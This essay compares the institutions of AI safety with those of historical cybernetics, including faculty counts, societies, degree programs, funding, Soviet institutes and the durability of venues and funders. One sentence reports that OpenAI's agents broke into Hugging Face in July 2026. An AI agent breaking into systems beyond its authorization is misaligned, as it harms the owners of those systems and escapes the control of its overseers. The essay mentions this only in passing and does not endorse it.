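Before the adjustment, cybernetics would have needed at least 102 professors in 1965 to match AI safety's share of science. After the adjustment, it might have needed only 28. AI safety's share is larger only if the number of professors working on cybernetics was below these figures.

AI safety's lead on this marker is doubtful, because cybernetics in 1965 may well have matched its count of 86. The AI safety lists include people with only a slight connection to the subject, so a fair list for 1965 should include such people too. BCL's publications alone have just over a hundred authors, though many were students or visitors, and MIT and Chicago also had cybernetics research. AI safety's lists are also international, so the 1965 list should include Soviet professors, who could easily bring the total above 86.

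### Adjusting the other markers

The society marker gives a clearer result. The American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members, while the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris drew over 800 people. But since 1979, American doctorates have grown 1.9 times and federal research spending 2.5 times after inflation. Adjusted for that growth, 800 people now are equivalent to 320 to 430 in 1979, so AI safety's two-to-one lead disappears. The comparison is rough because people can attend a conference without joining a society, and because the growth figures are American while the attendees came from 65 countries.

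AI safety falls further behind cybernetics in degree programs after the adjustment. Cybernetics had four programs in 1972, which would be about seven today if they had grown in line with doctorates. AI safety has two. Seven is a rough estimate because the growth rate is American and two of the four programs were British.

AI safety almost certainly still leads in money after adjusting for the growth in federal research spending. The $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025 equals about 0.6% of federal research spending, and the same share in 1965 would have been about $25 million. Umpleby calls the Biological Computer Laboratory the leading American centre for cybernetics research in the 1960s and early 1970s, and at the start of 1968 it had six sponsored projects. If each brought in $100,000 a year, which is a probably generous guess, about 40 such laboratories would have been needed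 to spend $25 million. The United States had far fewer than that, although Soviet spending could have been much larger.

Adjusting the number of journals for growth makes little sense, because computer scientists now publish mainly at conferences and an online journal can publish any number of papers. Adjusting the number of state institutes is also a problem, because all the cybernetics ones were Soviet and the growth figures are American.

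### Comparisons that don't work

The two sets of state institutes are similar in number but differ in purpose. Today's AI safety institutes mostly test private companies' products, while many of the Soviet institutes were meant to help the state run the economy. The CIA described one Soviet system that used computers to plan and control a steel mill. A Party council on managing "economic and social processes" guided the program's philosophy. The closest modern equivalent would be a government office that uses AI to improve public administration, which few people would count as AI safety.

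Still, Soviet cybernetics included serious research. The CIA thought Soviet work on pattern recognition had reached a fairly high level by 1965. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) points out that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked out much of the theory of how machines learn from examples, were both students of the Soviet cyberneticist Alexander Lerner. Leaving out every institute that did economic planning could therefore remove some good science as well.

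Fellowships like those at MATS had no close counterpart in cybernetics. The nearest equivalent at BCL was paid work on a research project while earning a degree. Counting each of the 2,000 fellows as a doctoral student could make AI safety look far better at training people than it is. The fair comparison is between numbers of doctorates, but those figures are missing for both fields.

People have also used both names very broadly. In 1969 the president of the International Association of Cybernetics was still asking "But after all what is cybernetics?", according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a technical review with a long section on history. Narrow definitions would remove several of the Soviet institutes and both of York's lectureships from the table. The worst mistake would be to count one field broadly and the other narrowly, because almost any field could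 come out ahead that way.

### Posts, leaders and venues

Numbers matter less if the things counted are about to disappear. Cybernetics probably did better on permanent posts than AI safety has so far. The University of Reading taught cybernetics for at least 49 years, so it must have replaced many departing teachers with others who could teach the subject. No department needs to hire replacements who can teach AI safety. In both fields, though, most professors have held posts in other subjects.

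AI safety organizations have survived changes of leader better than American cybernetics did. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the website behind the Alignment Forum have both outlasted such changes, while BCL closed when von Foerster retired. But the institute in Kiev has continued for over forty years since its founding director died, and no AI safety organization is old enough to match that.

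Control of venues is more complicated. The American Society for Cybernetics lost its journal to the publisher. AI safety researchers have avoided that danger by self-publishing much of their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" where young researchers can find training, money and readers without leaving the field. In the article, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may think there is no time to write papers.

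A publisher can't take over a forum that the field runs itself, but a department can ignore it when deciding whom to promote. The cyberneticians' journal could help an author's career, but the society could not control what it printed. The Alignment Journal could give AI safety both advantages if it lasts.

### Buyers who look secure

AI safety has customers that BCL never had. AI companies want models that follow instructions, so they already use alignment methods in their products, and governments want to know what advanced models can do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it should also be easier to explain to a minister why someone needs to study how to control AI agents.

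But a cyberneticist in 1965 could have been just as confident. Governments on both sides of the Cold War were interested in the field. According to the CIA, some Soviets believed that the success of their cybernetics program would decide the contest between East and West.

This confidence didn't protect BCL, which had lost most of its projects by the start of 1971. Federal research spending fell by only about 8% after inflation between fiscal years 1968 and 1971, so a general shortage of research money can't explain the loss. A field can evidently lose its funders while the government spends nearly as much on research as before.

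The American officials who worried about a "cybernetics gap" wanted to keep up with the Soviet Union. Many politicians now support AI to stay ahead of China. That gives them a reason to fund larger data centres, but only sometimes to fund safety research, and they may see a test that delays a new model as an obstacle.

A company's need for a reliable product is a better source of support because it doesn't depend on who is in office. Norwegian industry's similar need for control systems has helped support the cybernetics department in Trondheim since the 1950s. AI safety's buyers look more secure than BCL's did, but mainly for research that improves products. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers is more like insurance, which buyers often cut when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

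### Who has compared the two fields?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of AI safety's institutions with those of cybernetics. Writers who discuss both fields mostly cover ideas, or the rivalry between cybernetics and early AI.

Cybernetic Forests' essay *We Need To Come Back From The Future* compares Wiener's thinking with present-day arguments about alignment and the far future. It defends him against the charge that cybernetics was a prototype for the worst habits of technology companies, and credits him as one of the first to ask which activities should be left to humans. It also suggests that cybernetics missed out on military funding because Wiener refused to do military work. This may be truer of Wiener's own research, but it doesn't fit BCL, which depended on Air Force funding.

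Others blame the AI researchers of the time. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* quotes a claim that by the mid-1960s the supporters of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules, had taken control of national funding and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". If this were right, AI safety would have reason to fear competition from the much larger business of making AI more capable. But support for BCL, the leading American laboratory, held up until 1969, so at least in its case the date is too early. The paper is also unreliable on this history, since it dates the Macy conferences from 1941 to 1960.

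Umpleby describes a quieter separation, at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, between people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs. The two groups had little contact afterwards. This counts against the parallel with AI safety, because AI safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers and many work for the companies that build the models. They are therefore less likely to be left behind by a change in technology, but others are more likely to choose their research questions.

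Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest funder. He chose its eight cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016. They included bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), but not cybernetics. He concluded that the obvious ways to build a young field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, centres and professorships, often work. Cybernetics would have been a useful ninth case because it had conferences, laboratories and journals but few professorships, and in the United States these were not enough to sustain the field.

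The closest link between the fields is Wiener's 1960 warning that if we build a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Stuart Russell has quoted this passage as an early statement of the alignment problem. No department or doctoral program took up the question when Wiener died in 1964, and few researchers worked on it for the next forty years.
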